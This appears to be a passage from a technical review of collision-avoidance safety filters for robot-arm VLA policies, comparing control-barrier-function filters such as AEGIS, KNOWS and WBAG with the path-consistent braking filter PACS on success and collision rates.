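In the first version, α(h) was 10h and the robot received 20 commands per second. At an approach speed of 0.2 m/s, the filter would begin to act when the ellipsoids were only 2 cm apart, and it would let the robot close at most half of the remaining gap in each step. The correction took 0.36 milliseconds on average, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needed to compute its actions.

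### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if perception works and the ellipsoids around the gripper and the obstacle start apart. For perception to work, the vision-language model must identify the right obstacle, and the measured points must represent it completely, so that each ellipsoid fully encloses its object.

The proof relies on an earlier result that h is a valid CBF for ellipsoids. The filter therefore keeps the two ellipsoids apart, which also keeps the objects inside them apart.

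The theorem covers only one obstacle and the gripper, not the forearm or any other object in the scene. It does not address whether the robot completes its task, and it assumes that the arm follows the corrected command accurately.

The filtered robot still collided in 31.1 percent of test episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to perception and modelling. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may pick the wrong region, the cleaning may leave the ellipsoid too small, or an unprotected part of the arm may hit the obstacle.

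Plots in the first version show h staying positive throughout the sampled episodes, which means only that the program kept its estimated ellipsoids apart. If the obstacle's ellipsoid is too small, h can be positive while the gripper is pushing the real object. Better perception would not prevent every collision. Park and colleagues gave a similar filter the obstacle's true location and still recorded collisions in 4 to 36 percent of episodes, depending on the tasks.

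### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *SafeLIBERO Benchmark Overview* explains that the arm rarely collides with objects in the original LIBERO scenes, so a policy can score well without avoiding anything. SafeLIBERO takes four tasks from each of four LIBERO suites, 16 in all, and adds obstacles such as moka pots, milk cartons, wine bottles and books.

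The Spatial suite varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the item to pick up, and Goal varies the instruction. Long combines two goals in one task, such as putting a can of soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket. Each task has two obstacle levels. In Level I the obstacle stands close to the target object, and in Level II it is further away but blocks the robot's path. For some tasks the two levels hardly differ. The benchmark has 50 episodes for each task at each level, or 1,600 in total. Each episode has fixed starting positions, so researchers can run different methods from the same starts.

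The code in *SafeLIBERO Benchmark* records a collision when the designated obstacle has moved more than about 1 mm. A slight nudge therefore counts as much as knocking the obstacle over. Hitting the table or another object does not count. The robot has 15 seconds to finish a task in the first three suites and 27.5 seconds in the Long suite.

### What the filter changed

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO. These are their current results when the gripper can both move and rotate, in percent of episodes:

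| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, all suites | 17.1 | 68.9 |
| Task completed, all suites | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Task completed, Long suite | 54.3 | 46.3 |

Success on the Long suite fell by 8 points while the overall rate rose by 9.7, so success on the other three suites must have risen by almost 16 points on average.

The drop on Long is 32 fewer completed episodes out of 400. If the episodes are independent, the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the drop could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. Later tests with similar filters did not reproduce the drop. When Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS under a different protocol in *VLPSA*, success on Long rose from 39.5 to 45.0 percent. Park and colleagues found increases of 1 to 2 points. Both groups gave the filter the correct obstacle, so errors in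 naming or locating the obstacle may explain part of the original drop.

The comparison also depends on how well the policy does without a filter. In the first version of the paper, the gripper could not rotate, and success on Long was 35.8 percent without the filter and 43.8 percent with it. Allowing rotation raised unfiltered success by 18.5 points but filtered success by only 2.5, so the filter now lowered success instead of appearing to raise it. Across all suites, the filtered robot's success rate hardly changed with rotation, going from 68.1 to 67.5 percent, although Hu and colleagues had expected a large gain because the robot could turn to fit through narrow gaps. The first version's collision-free rate of 77.9 percent, which some later papers still cite, also comes from the tests without rotation.

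Hu and colleagues do not report the safe success rate. Since 67.5 percent of episodes succeeded and 68.9 percent were free of collisions, it could be anywhere from 36.4 to 67.5 percent. In their rerun, Wilkinson and colleagues measured 54.4 percent with the filter and 18.3 percent without it.

### How a filter can raise success

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter can raise a policy's success rate even though it overrides the policy's actions, because avoiding collisions is often necessary for success in a cluttered scene. An obstacle that the robot knocks over can fall onto the target or hide it from the camera. The arm can also get stuck on a heavy object such as a moka pot. SafeLIBERO lets episodes continue after a collision, so the higher success rate is not simply a result of stopping those episodes early.

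The rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues supports this. Their figures imply that π0.5 without a filter completed 79 percent of its collision-free episodes but only 40 percent of those with a collision. Some of this difference may arise because hard scenes cause both collisions and failures. But many collisions do not stop the robot from completing the task. In Hu and colleagues' current results, the unfiltered robot succeeded despite a collision in at least 40.7 percent of episodes, since 57.8 percent succeeded and only 17.1 percent were free of collisions. Preventing such a collision cannot raise the success rate, and the detour may lower it.

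The first version's results for individual tasks include examples of both effects. These tests did not allow rotation, and each figure is a percentage of 50 episodes:

| Task and level | No collision, without → with filter | Task completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Put the milk in the basket, Level I | 0 → 78 | 0 → 74 |
| Put the chocolate pudding in the basket, Level I | 0 → 32 | 6 → 92 |
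| Move the bowl from the ramekin to the plate, Level I | 36 → 58 | 62 → 48 |
| Put the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket, Level II | 22 → 98 | 36 → 30 |

The milk task fits the argument because, without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle every time and never succeeded. More surprisingly, in the pudding task the filtered robot succeeded in 92 percent of episodes but avoided a collision in only 32 percent, so in at least 60 percent it moved the obstacle and still completed the task. The filter may have helped there by making collisions gentler, which the collision rate does not measure.

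In the soup and tomato sauce task, the filter prevented almost every collision, but the robot completed three fewer episodes, a difference that could easily be chance. At least 68 percent of the filtered episodes failed without a collision, compared with at most 22 percent of the unfiltered ones, so the filter mostly replaced collisions with other failures. In these tests, success fell in 5 of the benchmark's 32 scenarios, 3 of them in Long.

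Long tasks give the filter more opportunities to interfere, because the robot has to reach for two objects and place both. A detour during the first half can also leave the robot in a poor position for the second. This is consistent with Pakdamansavoji's experiments with changing scenes, where policies that completed a disturbed instruction were still less likely to complete the next one. Hu and colleagues did not record which half of a Long task failed, so this explanation cannot be tested with their results.

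### Safe but lost

Hu and colleagues describe episodes in which the robot avoids the obstacle and then fails to complete the task. They call the cause "safety-induced distribution shift". The filter pushes the arm into positions that are rare or absent in the training data, such as unusually high above the table or far to one side. The policy then behaves erratically and does not bring the arm back to the goal.

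The gripper can easily end up in a high position because of the ellipsoid's shape. If it meets the upper half of an ellipsoid standing on a table, the surface slopes up and away from it, so the filtered command moves the gripper upwards. Once the gripper is clear of the obstacle, the filter stops intervening, and nothing in the quadratic program brings the arm back down. Only the policy can do that, and it may not have been trained on observations from that height.

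Hu and colleagues conclude that the base policy's ability to generalise limits how often a filtered robot can succeed. They suggest training VLAs on data that covers these unfamiliar positions, an idea that Huang and colleagues later tested on a real arm.

They say that distribution shift often causes these failures but do not count how many. From their overall results, the share of episodes that failed without a collision could be anywhere between 1.4 and 32.5 percent. In the rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues, that share on Long was 3.8 percent without the filter and 33.8 percent with it. These figures would include any episodes that failed for reasons other than distribution shift, such as a stall in front of the obstacle.

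For a proper count, researchers would first record the proposed action, the executed action and the robot's position at every step. They could then select the episodes in which the filter intervened, no collision occurred and the task failed. To decide whether a position was unfamiliar, they would need to measure its distance from the positions in the demonstrations and compare it with a threshold set in advance, such as the distance that covers 95 percent of held-out demonstration states.

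They would also have to check whether the robot would have succeeded without the filter. If they only switched the filter off, the robot might hit the obstacle and fail for that reason. In a simulator, they could keep the obstacle visible to the cameras but let the arm pass through it. The policy would then get the same kind of camera images, but collisions couldn't ruin the task. Because π0.5 starts each action chunk from random noise, they would need several runs from each starting position, both with and without the filter.

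The same method could distinguish distribution shift from a stall. Researchers could pause a failing episode after the filter's last large correction, switch the filter off, let the arm pass through the obstacle, and let the policy continue with a fresh time limit. If the policy still fails much more often than it does from ordinary positions, the position is the problem. If it succeeds, the policy can handle the position, and the filter was still blocking its way.

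## Filters that block the object the robot has to touch

AEGIS guards against only one named obstacle. Guarding against every object in the scene would be safer, but a manipulator has to touch the objects it works with. If the task is to put a bowl on a plate, a filter that treats the bowl as an obstacle interferes throughout the task.

Here the goal lies inside the forbidden region, unlike in the disc example, where it lay behind the obstacle and the robot could go around. No controller that obeys the filter can reach it, so retraining the policy cannot help, and someone has to correct the filter's list of obstacles.

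A mistake in the middle of a grasp is worse. Once the gripper surrounds the bowl, their ellipsoids overlap and h is negative. The safety condition then requires h to rise, so even holding still violates it. With α(h) = 10h, as in the first version of AEGIS, an overlap of 5 cm would make the filter back the gripper away at 0.5 m/s. If the gripper has already closed, the bowl moves with it, so the retreat continues. Wilkinson and colleagues call this "catastrophic self-evasion".

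One filter avoids blocking the objects the robot has to touch by editing a map of occupied space. A detector draws boxes around the pick-up and placement targets, and the program clears the map inside those boxes and keeps the held object off the map. This works if the detector finds the right objects, though clearing a box would also clear any part of an obstacle inside it.

### Reading the target from the policy's attention

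KNOWS, which Park and colleagues at UCLA published in June 2026, uses the policy itself to identify the target object. The policy π0.5 is a transformer, a network that splits its input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of an image. At each layer, several attention heads compute weights that set how much each token draws on the others. For one head, the weights between the action tokens and the image patches form a coarse map of which parts of the image influence the robot's next movements.

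The team ran four episodes to choose a head, one for each task in the Spatial suite at Level I. They looked for the head with the most weight on the object to pick up during the reach and on the destination during placement. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it for every suite without changing the policy.

While the robot runs, KNOWS adds up the weight that falls on each object over a window of recent frames, because a single frame is noisy. It then computes a density:

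d = (total attention on the object) / (total visible area of the object)

Dividing each object's total attention by its area keeps large objects from scoring higher just because they fill more of the picture. If a box receives 0.3 units of attention over 6,000 pixels and a can receives 0.2 over 1,000, the can has four times the attention density.

KNOWS treats the object with the highest density as the target if that density exceeds the second-highest by a set margin. It then applies a CBF constraint to every object except the target. If the difference is too small, it applies the constraint to every object.

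That default reduces the risk of collisions, but it blocks the real target whenever no object has a clear lead. A wrong choice also blocks the real target, and it leaves another object unprotected. The rule exempts only one object at a time, although a robot putting a bowl on a plate touches both.

KNOWS also tracks objects that move. It fits the ellipsoids once, at the start, but updates their centres at every step with a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in the camera image. If the arm hides an object, its ellipsoid stays at the last known position. The procedure takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands per second. Extracting the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds of that time. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot stops.

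### More safe successes, sometimes fewer successes

For their tests, Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with no filter and with a fixed filter, which receives the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it. Each row below covers 200 episodes per method, and the figures are percentages:

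| Suite and level | Success: none / fixed / KNOWS | Safe success: none / fixed / KNOWS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, III | 86.5 / 79.5 / 66.5 | 14.5 / 34.0 / 54.5 |
| Object, III | 48.5 / 51.0 / 78.5 | 44.0 / 40.0 / 70.5 |
| Goal, III | 79.0 / 79.0 / 86.0 | 9.0 / 9.5 / 63.5 |
| Long, III | 63.5 / 44.5 / 45.5 | 18.0 / 18.5 / 34.5 |
| Long, II | 47.0 / 48.0 / 35.0 | 14.5 / 42.5 / 24.0 |

On the Spatial suite with moving obstacles, KNOWS raised the rate of success without a collision by 40 percentage points but lowered the overall success rate by 20. The share of episodes in which the robot completed the task but had a collision fell from 72 percent without a filter to 12 percent with KNOWS. In net terms, two thirds of that 60-point drop became collision-free successes and one third became failures. Episodes that failed without a collision rose from 1 to 16.5 percent. Whether the filter is worth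 using here depends on how much harm a collision does.

KNOWS raised plain success in seven of the twelve combinations of suite and level and lowered it in five. Outside the Long suite, the direction mostly depends on whether collisions were making the task fail. On Object III, the unfiltered robot completed only 9 percent of the episodes in which it collided, and KNOWS raised success by 30 points. On Spatial III, it completed 85 percent of such episodes, so preventing collisions could raise success only a little, and the detours lowered it.

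The Long suite does not fit this pattern. The unfiltered robot completed only 39 to 55 percent of its episodes with a collision, so there was room to improve, yet filtering lowered success at all three levels, including from 47 to 35 percent at Level II. KNOWS also had a lower success rate there than the fixed filter and a higher collision rate (39.5 percent against 14).

Wrong targets could explain this, since they cause collisions and failures together. But KNOWS also guards more objects than the fixed filter and has to locate them from camera images, and the comparison changes all of this at once. It includes no run that keeps the target among the obstacles, and no counts of wrong targets, interventions or emergency stops. The experiments therefore show that KNOWS as a whole makes safe success much more common when obstacles move, but not how much of that comes from exempting the target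 or what causes the losses on Long.

Park and colleagues also recorded the chosen attention head in 80 Long episodes at Level I while the fixed filter was running. They measured its attention density on the target early in each episode, before the robot had picked anything up. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the higher density 89 percent of the time. Early attention on the destination, which the robot did not need yet, hardly distinguished successful episodes from failed ones.

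This is a correlation, but it suggests that some Long episodes go wrong because the policy never attends strongly to its target. KNOWS might then find no clear target and guard the whole scene, which would block the robot when its policy is already doing badly, though this is a conjecture.

### Filters learned from images

A filter does not need to be told which object the robot has to touch if it is designed to prevent harmful outcomes rather than contact. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a filter to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The robot may grasp, drag and lift the bag as long as the Skittles stay inside.

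The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after an action. The researchers labelled images that showed a spill and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to be negative for those and positive for the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to approximate a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, a spill is unavoidable. The filter lets the policy act while V stays above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned safety policy.

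The team tested this filter on two diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from random samples. The weaker one had learned from people lifting a sealed bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced its spills from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. The stronger one had learned to grasp the bag safely and spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The researchers conclude that the filter does not impede a strong policy.

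That is good evidence that the filter leaves a safe policy alone, but the strong policy needed almost no correction, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the filter has to act. The researchers also counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so the results would exclude any missed grasps the filter caused.

A follow-up from the same laboratory fills this gap. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations of the Skittles task. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements, which made the policy behave differently:

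| Policy's behaviour | No filter | Switching filter | Smooth filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 successes | 20 successes | 20 successes |
| Unsafe | 20 spills | 18 stalls, 2 successes | 20 successes |
| Mixed | 17 spills, 3 successes | 19 stalls, 1 success | 12 stalls, 8 successes |

The first row agrees with the earlier finding. In the other two rows, the switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead in almost all of those cases, so it succeeded in 23 of 60 trials, the same as with no filter. With the smooth filter, LatentCBF, it succeeded in 48.

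When the switching filter intervenes, it discards the policy's command and sends one from the safety policy, which was trained only to avoid spills and not to lift the bag. The smooth filter instead looks for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. For that it needs a V that can compare actions well before a spill, and the classifier in the earlier method does not provide one. It gives nearly the same high value to every safe state and drops steeply close to a spill. V takes on a similar shape, so it barely distinguishes a slightly risky action from a harmless one until the last moment. The researchers prove a bound on how steep V can be:

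L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

L_V and L_ℓ are the greatest slopes of V and ℓ. L_f measures how much one time step can magnify a difference between two states, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. The bound holds if γL_f is below 1, and a gently sloping ℓ then limits the slope of V.

LatentCBF therefore penalises steep slopes when it trains ℓ. It also trains V on the task policy's actions, whereas earlier methods used only the safety policy's. Without the slope penalty, the same kind of filter stalled in all 20 trials with unsafe behaviour and in 17 of the 20 with mixed behaviour. But the switching filter in these trials used the same V as LatentCBF and still stalled, so the penalty alone was not enough.

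Nakamura and colleagues attribute the smooth filter's remaining stalls to distribution shift. Even with a better filter, the result therefore depends on the policy.

### What an intervention rate can show

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes its constraint from a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". It works much like the filters for the Skittles task, but it uses the vision-language part of π0.5 to encode the images and the sentence. It corrects simple hand-written controllers, not VLAs.

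They report the intervention rate as an average over episodes. These are the results for one filter that handles all the constraints in a task and works from images, in percent, over 50 scenes per task:

| Task | Success, without → with filter | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a block to a goal area | 100 → 40 | 18.4 |
| Wipe dirt off a table | 62 → 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0 → 52 | 31.6 |
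| Stack four blocks in a given order | 0 → 0 | 68.8 |

For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed. When the researchers trained a separate filter for each block colour, the four-block task had an intervention rate of 72.4 percent and a success rate of 2 percent.

In the last row, the robot never finished the task with or without the filter, so the result doesn't show that frequent interventions kept it from finishing. The controller always reaches for the nearest block, and the researchers arranged the blocks so that the nearest one was wrong at the start. The filter had to steer the arm to the right block, so a high intervention rate was part of the design.

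In 64 percent of the four-block episodes, the robot grasped only correct blocks but still failed. Sometimes the filter left the gripper in a pose from which it could not grasp the block, or moved the arm out of the camera's view. In other episodes, the arm knocked over the blocks it had already stacked.

The clearest losses come with the lowest intervention rates. In the wiping task, the filter overrode one command in eight, and the robot removed about a tenth as much dirt as it did without the filter. Halving the intervention rate doesn't necessarily improve task success. When the filters for the carrying task received exact object positions instead of images, the robot succeeded 60 percent of the time with the general filter, which intervened at 8.8 percent of steps, and 62 percent of the time with separate filters for each obstacle, which intervened at 17.7 percent.

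Distribution shift cannot explain the losses in carrying and wiping, because a hand-written controller has no training data. Tabbara and colleagues describe arms that jitter in front of an obstacle while the controller keeps following its fixed plan, a stall like the one in front of the disc. When two obstacles stand close together, the filter may also steer the arm away from one and into the other.

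Another test checked whether the filter confused forbidden and permitted objects. Each scene had one object that the robot was instructed to avoid and one that the instruction did not mention, and the controller drove the arm towards each in turn. In the carrying scenes, the arm touched the permitted object in 74 percent of runs and the forbidden one in 26 percent. In the wiping scenes, the figures were 56 and 38 percent. The filter clearly responded to the instruction, but the arm still failed to reach the permitted object in 26 percent of carrying runs and 44 percent of wiping runs.

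### Guarding more of the arm and more of the scene

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock something over. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds a constraint to the quadratic program. The filter updates the obstacle's position every five steps by tracking points on it in the camera image.

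In simulations with π0.5, averaged over six patterns of obstacle motion, the filter cut collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 percent and raised safe success from 29.4 to 50.4 percent. Plain success went from 62.9 to 61.4 percent, a change too uncertain to show whether the filter lowered it. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

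Agarwal compared the five-ellipsoid filter with a gripper-only version around stationary obstacles. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well lowered collisions from 31.3 to 25.2 percent. Success fell from 65.6 to 61.6 percent, which could be chance. Episodes that failed without a collision made up 1.5 percent of the total with no filter, 17.1 percent with the gripper-only filter and 21.9 percent with all five ellipsoids. Most of that increase came with the gripper ellipsoid.

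More accurate tracking of the obstacle can also improve both safety and success, because a misplaced ellipsoid blocks free space and leaves part of the real obstacle uncovered. In a test where the obstacle moved 30 cm, Agarwal used its true motion instead of the position estimated from images. Collisions fell from 22.4 to 20.2 percent, and success rose from 64.7 to 68.6 percent.

The same study gives another reason to distrust intervention rates. Agarwal ran π0.5 in a faster configuration, with a shorter input and five flow-matching steps instead of ten. The filter corrected about a quarter of the control steps in both configurations. But when the obstacle moved 30 cm, the faster configuration lowered the success rate with the filter by 4.2 percentage points, while the success rate without the filter did not change significantly.

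Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, increased the number of guarded objects as well as the coverage of the arm. They ran π0.5 on the 1,600 static SafeLIBERO episodes and counted an episode as safe only if no object outside the task moved more than 1 cm. The simulator told the filters which objects the robot had to touch, so the filters could not confuse targets with obstacles. These are the main results, in percent:

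| Filter | Safe episodes | Safe success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 19.0 | 58.6 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, one obstacle | 72.9 | 55.6 | 63.7 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, all non-task objects | 82.8 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| WBAG: whole arm and held object, all non-task objects, close-fitting shapes | 97.4 | 59.4 | 60.1 |

Guarding every object instead of one made the robot safer but lowered its success rate by 13 points. The extra constraints interfered more with the task even though the filter had the right target. On the Goal suite, guarding every object made the robot less safe, with the share of safe episodes falling from 86.3 to 77.3 percent. Safe success fell from 76.8 to 52.3 percent.

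In tests by Zhen and colleagues on the Long suite, guarding every object lowered success from 38.3 to 24.3 percent. That drop is close to the 13-point gap between the fixed filter and KNOWS at Level II, so KNOWS might have lost those successes even with a perfect choice of target. Guarding every object doesn't explain the extra collisions under KNOWS, however, because it raised the share of safe episodes in the same tests.

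WBAG has the most constraints of the four filters but recovers most of the lost success. It replaces the ellipsoids with shapes that follow the surfaces of the arm and the objects more closely, which leaves more room to move. On Long, success rises from 24.3 to 51 percent. The coverage changes along with the shapes, so this comparison cannot prove that the shapes caused the gain. A narrower test kept the close-fitting shapes but protected the whole arm instead of only the gripper and held object. The overall success rate fell from 64.5 to 60.1 percent, while the rate of safe successes rose from 47 to 59.4 percent. In these tests, the number of constraints mattered less than how much free space they took away.

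Adding constraints also makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all. When that happens, KNOWS stops the robot, Agarwal's filter sends the policy's original command, and WBAG permits a violation but penalises it heavily. The same conflict can therefore end in a stall under one filter and a collision under another, which makes the filters' collision and success rates hard to compare.

Even with WBAG, 38 percent of episodes ended safely but left the task unfinished, compared with 2.3 percent without a filter. Zhen and colleagues propose filters that account for the policy and so preserve more of the task. Agarwal suggests passing the filter's corrections back to the policy.

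## Braking along the planned path instead of steering away

The filters described so far protect the robot mainly by changing its direction, which takes it into positions its policy wasn't trained on. Path-consistent braking changes only the speed. The robot stays on the path its policy planned, slows down or stops when something comes too close, and continues once the way is clear. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a filter built on this principle at the Technical University of Munich and Stanford University.

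In the earlier flat-wall example, the CBF filter cut the motion towards the wall but not the motion along it, which turned the robot from 11 to 45 degrees from head-on. A braking filter reaches the same approach speed by reducing both parts of the command to a fifth. The robot then moves at 0.1 m/s towards the wall and 0.02 m/s along it, still at 11 degrees and on its original line.

### How PACS decides when to brake

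PACS begins with the policy's action chunk, which on the real robot is a list of changes in the arm's joint angles. It adds the first h changes to the current joint angles, one after another, to get a series of waypoints:

q̂₀ = q(0), q̂ᵢ₊₁ = q̂ᵢ + Δq̂ᵢ

On the real robot, h was 6. PACS then computes the fastest motion that passes through all the waypoints without exceeding the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This assigns a time to every point on the path.

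Before the robot carries out the next short piece of this motion, PACS appends a stopping motion that brakes along the same path, then checks the combination by reachability analysis. It computes all the space a person could occupy before the robot has stopped, based on the person's measured position and assumed limits on their speed and acceleration, and allowing for sensor error and delay. It does the same for the arm. If the two regions never overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

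The robot starts in a safe state, and PACS verifies a stop for each piece of motion before the robot carries it out, so by induction a safe stop is always available. This guarantee holds only if measurement errors stay within their assumed bounds and nobody moves faster than the assumed limit. The filter can run 1,000 times per second, and each check takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

For example, suppose the gripper is moving at 0.5 m/s towards a hand that can itself move at up to 2 m/s, and the arm can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 0.1 seconds, in which the gripper covers 2.5 cm and the hand up to 20 cm. Ignoring sensor delay, the robot has to start braking when the hand is 22.5 cm away. At 0.25 m/s it stops in half the time and needs a gap of only about 10.6 cm, so moving more slowly lets it work closer to a person.

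When the robot and a person work side by side, PACS requires the robot to stop completely before the person could touch it. Contact is unavoidable when the robot hands over objects or feeds someone, so for those tasks PACS limits the arm's kinetic energy instead. The limit is 0.265 joules for contact with a freely moving hand, 0.014 joules if the hand could get clamped, and 0.001 joules near the eye.

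Braking also leaves the rest of the action chunk usable, unlike a sideways correction, because the robot stays on the planned path and only falls behind schedule. When the policy predicts again, PACS starts the new path from wherever the arm has stopped.

### Why the policy must not observe its speed

If the policy receives the robot's velocity as an input, braking to a stop halfway to a block puts the robot in an out-of-distribution state, because demonstrators rarely stop there. Römer and colleagues therefore give their real-robot policies only camera images and joint angles, which is also common in VLAs. The policy's inputs are then almost the same whether the arm is stopped at a position or moving through it, so the policy plans to continue the motion.

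Leaving out the velocity doesn't hide the speed from a policy that sees several past observations, because it can infer the speed from the change between them. The policies in the simulated tests could do this, since they received the gripper and object positions at the last two time steps, but braking still did not noticeably lower their success. The reason for excluding velocity is plausible, but the study did not compare policies with and without velocity inputs, so how much it matters in practice is unknown.

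### What braking cost in simulation

The simulated tests used three tasks from robomimic, a standard set of robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved over the table in fixed patterns while the robot worked. For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 200 human demonstrations. These are the success rates in percent, over 100 rollouts per task:

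| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gripper control, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| PACS trajectories, braking switched off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| PACS, full stop before contact | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |
| One action at a time, full stop before contact | 97 | 26 | 0 | 41 |
| CBF filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The effect of braking, measured by comparing PACS with and without it, was −1 or +2 points. With 300 rollouts per method, the 95 percent interval extends about 7 points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss.

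However, PACS as a whole lowered average success from 91 percent with direct control of the gripper to about 70 percent. Most of the drop came from the nut task. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles. The policies on the real robot predicted joint angles directly, so they did not need this conversion.

The fifth row comes from a version of PACS that plans a separate motion for each action instead of one motion for several. It brakes the same way PACS does but succeeded in only 41 percent of rollouts. Much of PACS's performance therefore comes from how it executes chunks of actions.

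That complicates the comparison with the CBF filter, which also controlled the joints. The study included no runs of the CBF setup with its filter switched off, so some of the failures with the can and the nut may come from how the robot executed the actions. But in the cube task, every other method lifted the cube in at least 92 percent of rollouts, so the filter itself probably caused most of the drop to 11 percent.

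### Sorting blocks beside a person

On a real Franka arm, the robot sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It also took blocks from a person's moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each result is the percentage of 30 rollouts in which the robot completed the task:

| Task and policy | No filter | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77 | 80 |
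| Handover, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77 | 80 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63 | 63 |

SmolVLA, a small open VLA, was the only VLA in the study. The researchers tested it only on the handover because it struggled with the other two tasks. It succeeded 24 times with PACS and 23 times without, which is encouraging, but the handover allows gentle contact, so the robot can often slow down where the sorting task would require a full stop. The direct comparison of braking with steering used only diffusion policies.

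Every rollout without a filter violated the safety rule at some point, while none with PACS did. A violation means that the robot could have hit a person moving as fast as assumed too hard, or in the sorting task could have hit them at all, not that it did hit anyone. PACS enforces this same rule, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the filter worked as designed. SafeLIBERO instead counts obstacles that have moved, so its safe success rates are not comparable with these.

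Römer and colleagues tested the CBF filter only on the sorting task. The robot succeeded in 13 of 30 rollouts (43 percent) with that filter and 24 of 30 (80 percent) with PACS. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about 14 to 60 percentage points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Successful rollouts took about 36 seconds with the CBF filter and 33 seconds with PACS.

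The researchers also plotted the gripper's path in randomly chosen rollouts over the region that the demonstrations covered. With PACS, the gripper slowed down near the person but stayed inside the region. The CBF filter often pushed it outside, and the policy then had trouble returning. When it did return, it usually took a few seconds.

These plots are more direct evidence of distribution shift than the AEGIS study offered, because they show where the robot went relative to its training data. But they are only examples, with no count of how many failed or successful rollouts left the region covered by that data. A gripper can also be in a familiar position while the arm or the scene is unfamiliar.

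### How far one CBF filter represents the others

The CBF filter in these tests followed a design from *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022). That design was developed for a robot kitchen, to adjust precomputed motions when a fryer basket or another object had shifted slightly, not for a learned policy that reacts to each correction.

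The published design includes a large safety margin. The distance between a robot and its surroundings can change abruptly in slope when a different part of the robot becomes the closest one, and the margin allows for errors in the filter's approximation of that slope. If u is the rate at which the gap h grows, by that approximation, and V is an upper limit on how fast any part of the robot can move, the filter requires

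u ≥ −αh + 2V

With V = 0.5 m/s and α = 10 per second, a stationary robot satisfies this condition only if the gap is at least 10 cm. If the gap is smaller, the robot has to back away, even from a stationary object. Below 5 cm, it cannot retreat fast enough to satisfy the condition. Römer and colleagues do not report the values of α or the margin in their version, so it is unclear how much this affected their results.

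The filter also makes the smallest change in joint velocities, which may not be the smallest change in the gripper's motion. Suppose the gripper is 0.8 m from the shoulder joint and 0.2 m from a wrist joint. A correction of 0.1 radians per second counts equally at either joint, but it can change the gripper's velocity by 8 cm/s at the shoulder and only 2 cm/s at the wrist.

Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, designed the OSCBF filter to avoid this. It penalises changes to the gripper's motion and, separately, changes to joint movements that leave the gripper where it is. In simulations that drove the arm towards the edge of the safe region, a joints-only filter disturbed the gripper's motion more than necessary. The PACS paper did not test OSCBF.

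Agarwal tested OSCBF and AEGIS on π0.5 with moving obstacles. Average task success was 62.9 percent without a filter, 62.6 percent with AEGIS and 65.2 percent with OSCBF. A filter that steers the robot away therefore doesn't necessarily reduce success to 4 percent.

These results do not show that steering works as well as braking, though. The obstacles moved at only 5 cm/s, and the robot still disturbed them in 36 percent of episodes with AEGIS and 49 percent with OSCBF. A filter that misses many collisions also interferes less with the policy. The policies and tasks also differ from those in the PACS tests. The direct comparison shows at most that braking beat one conservative CBF design around moving hazards, and it is still unknown how braking compares with a better CBF design.
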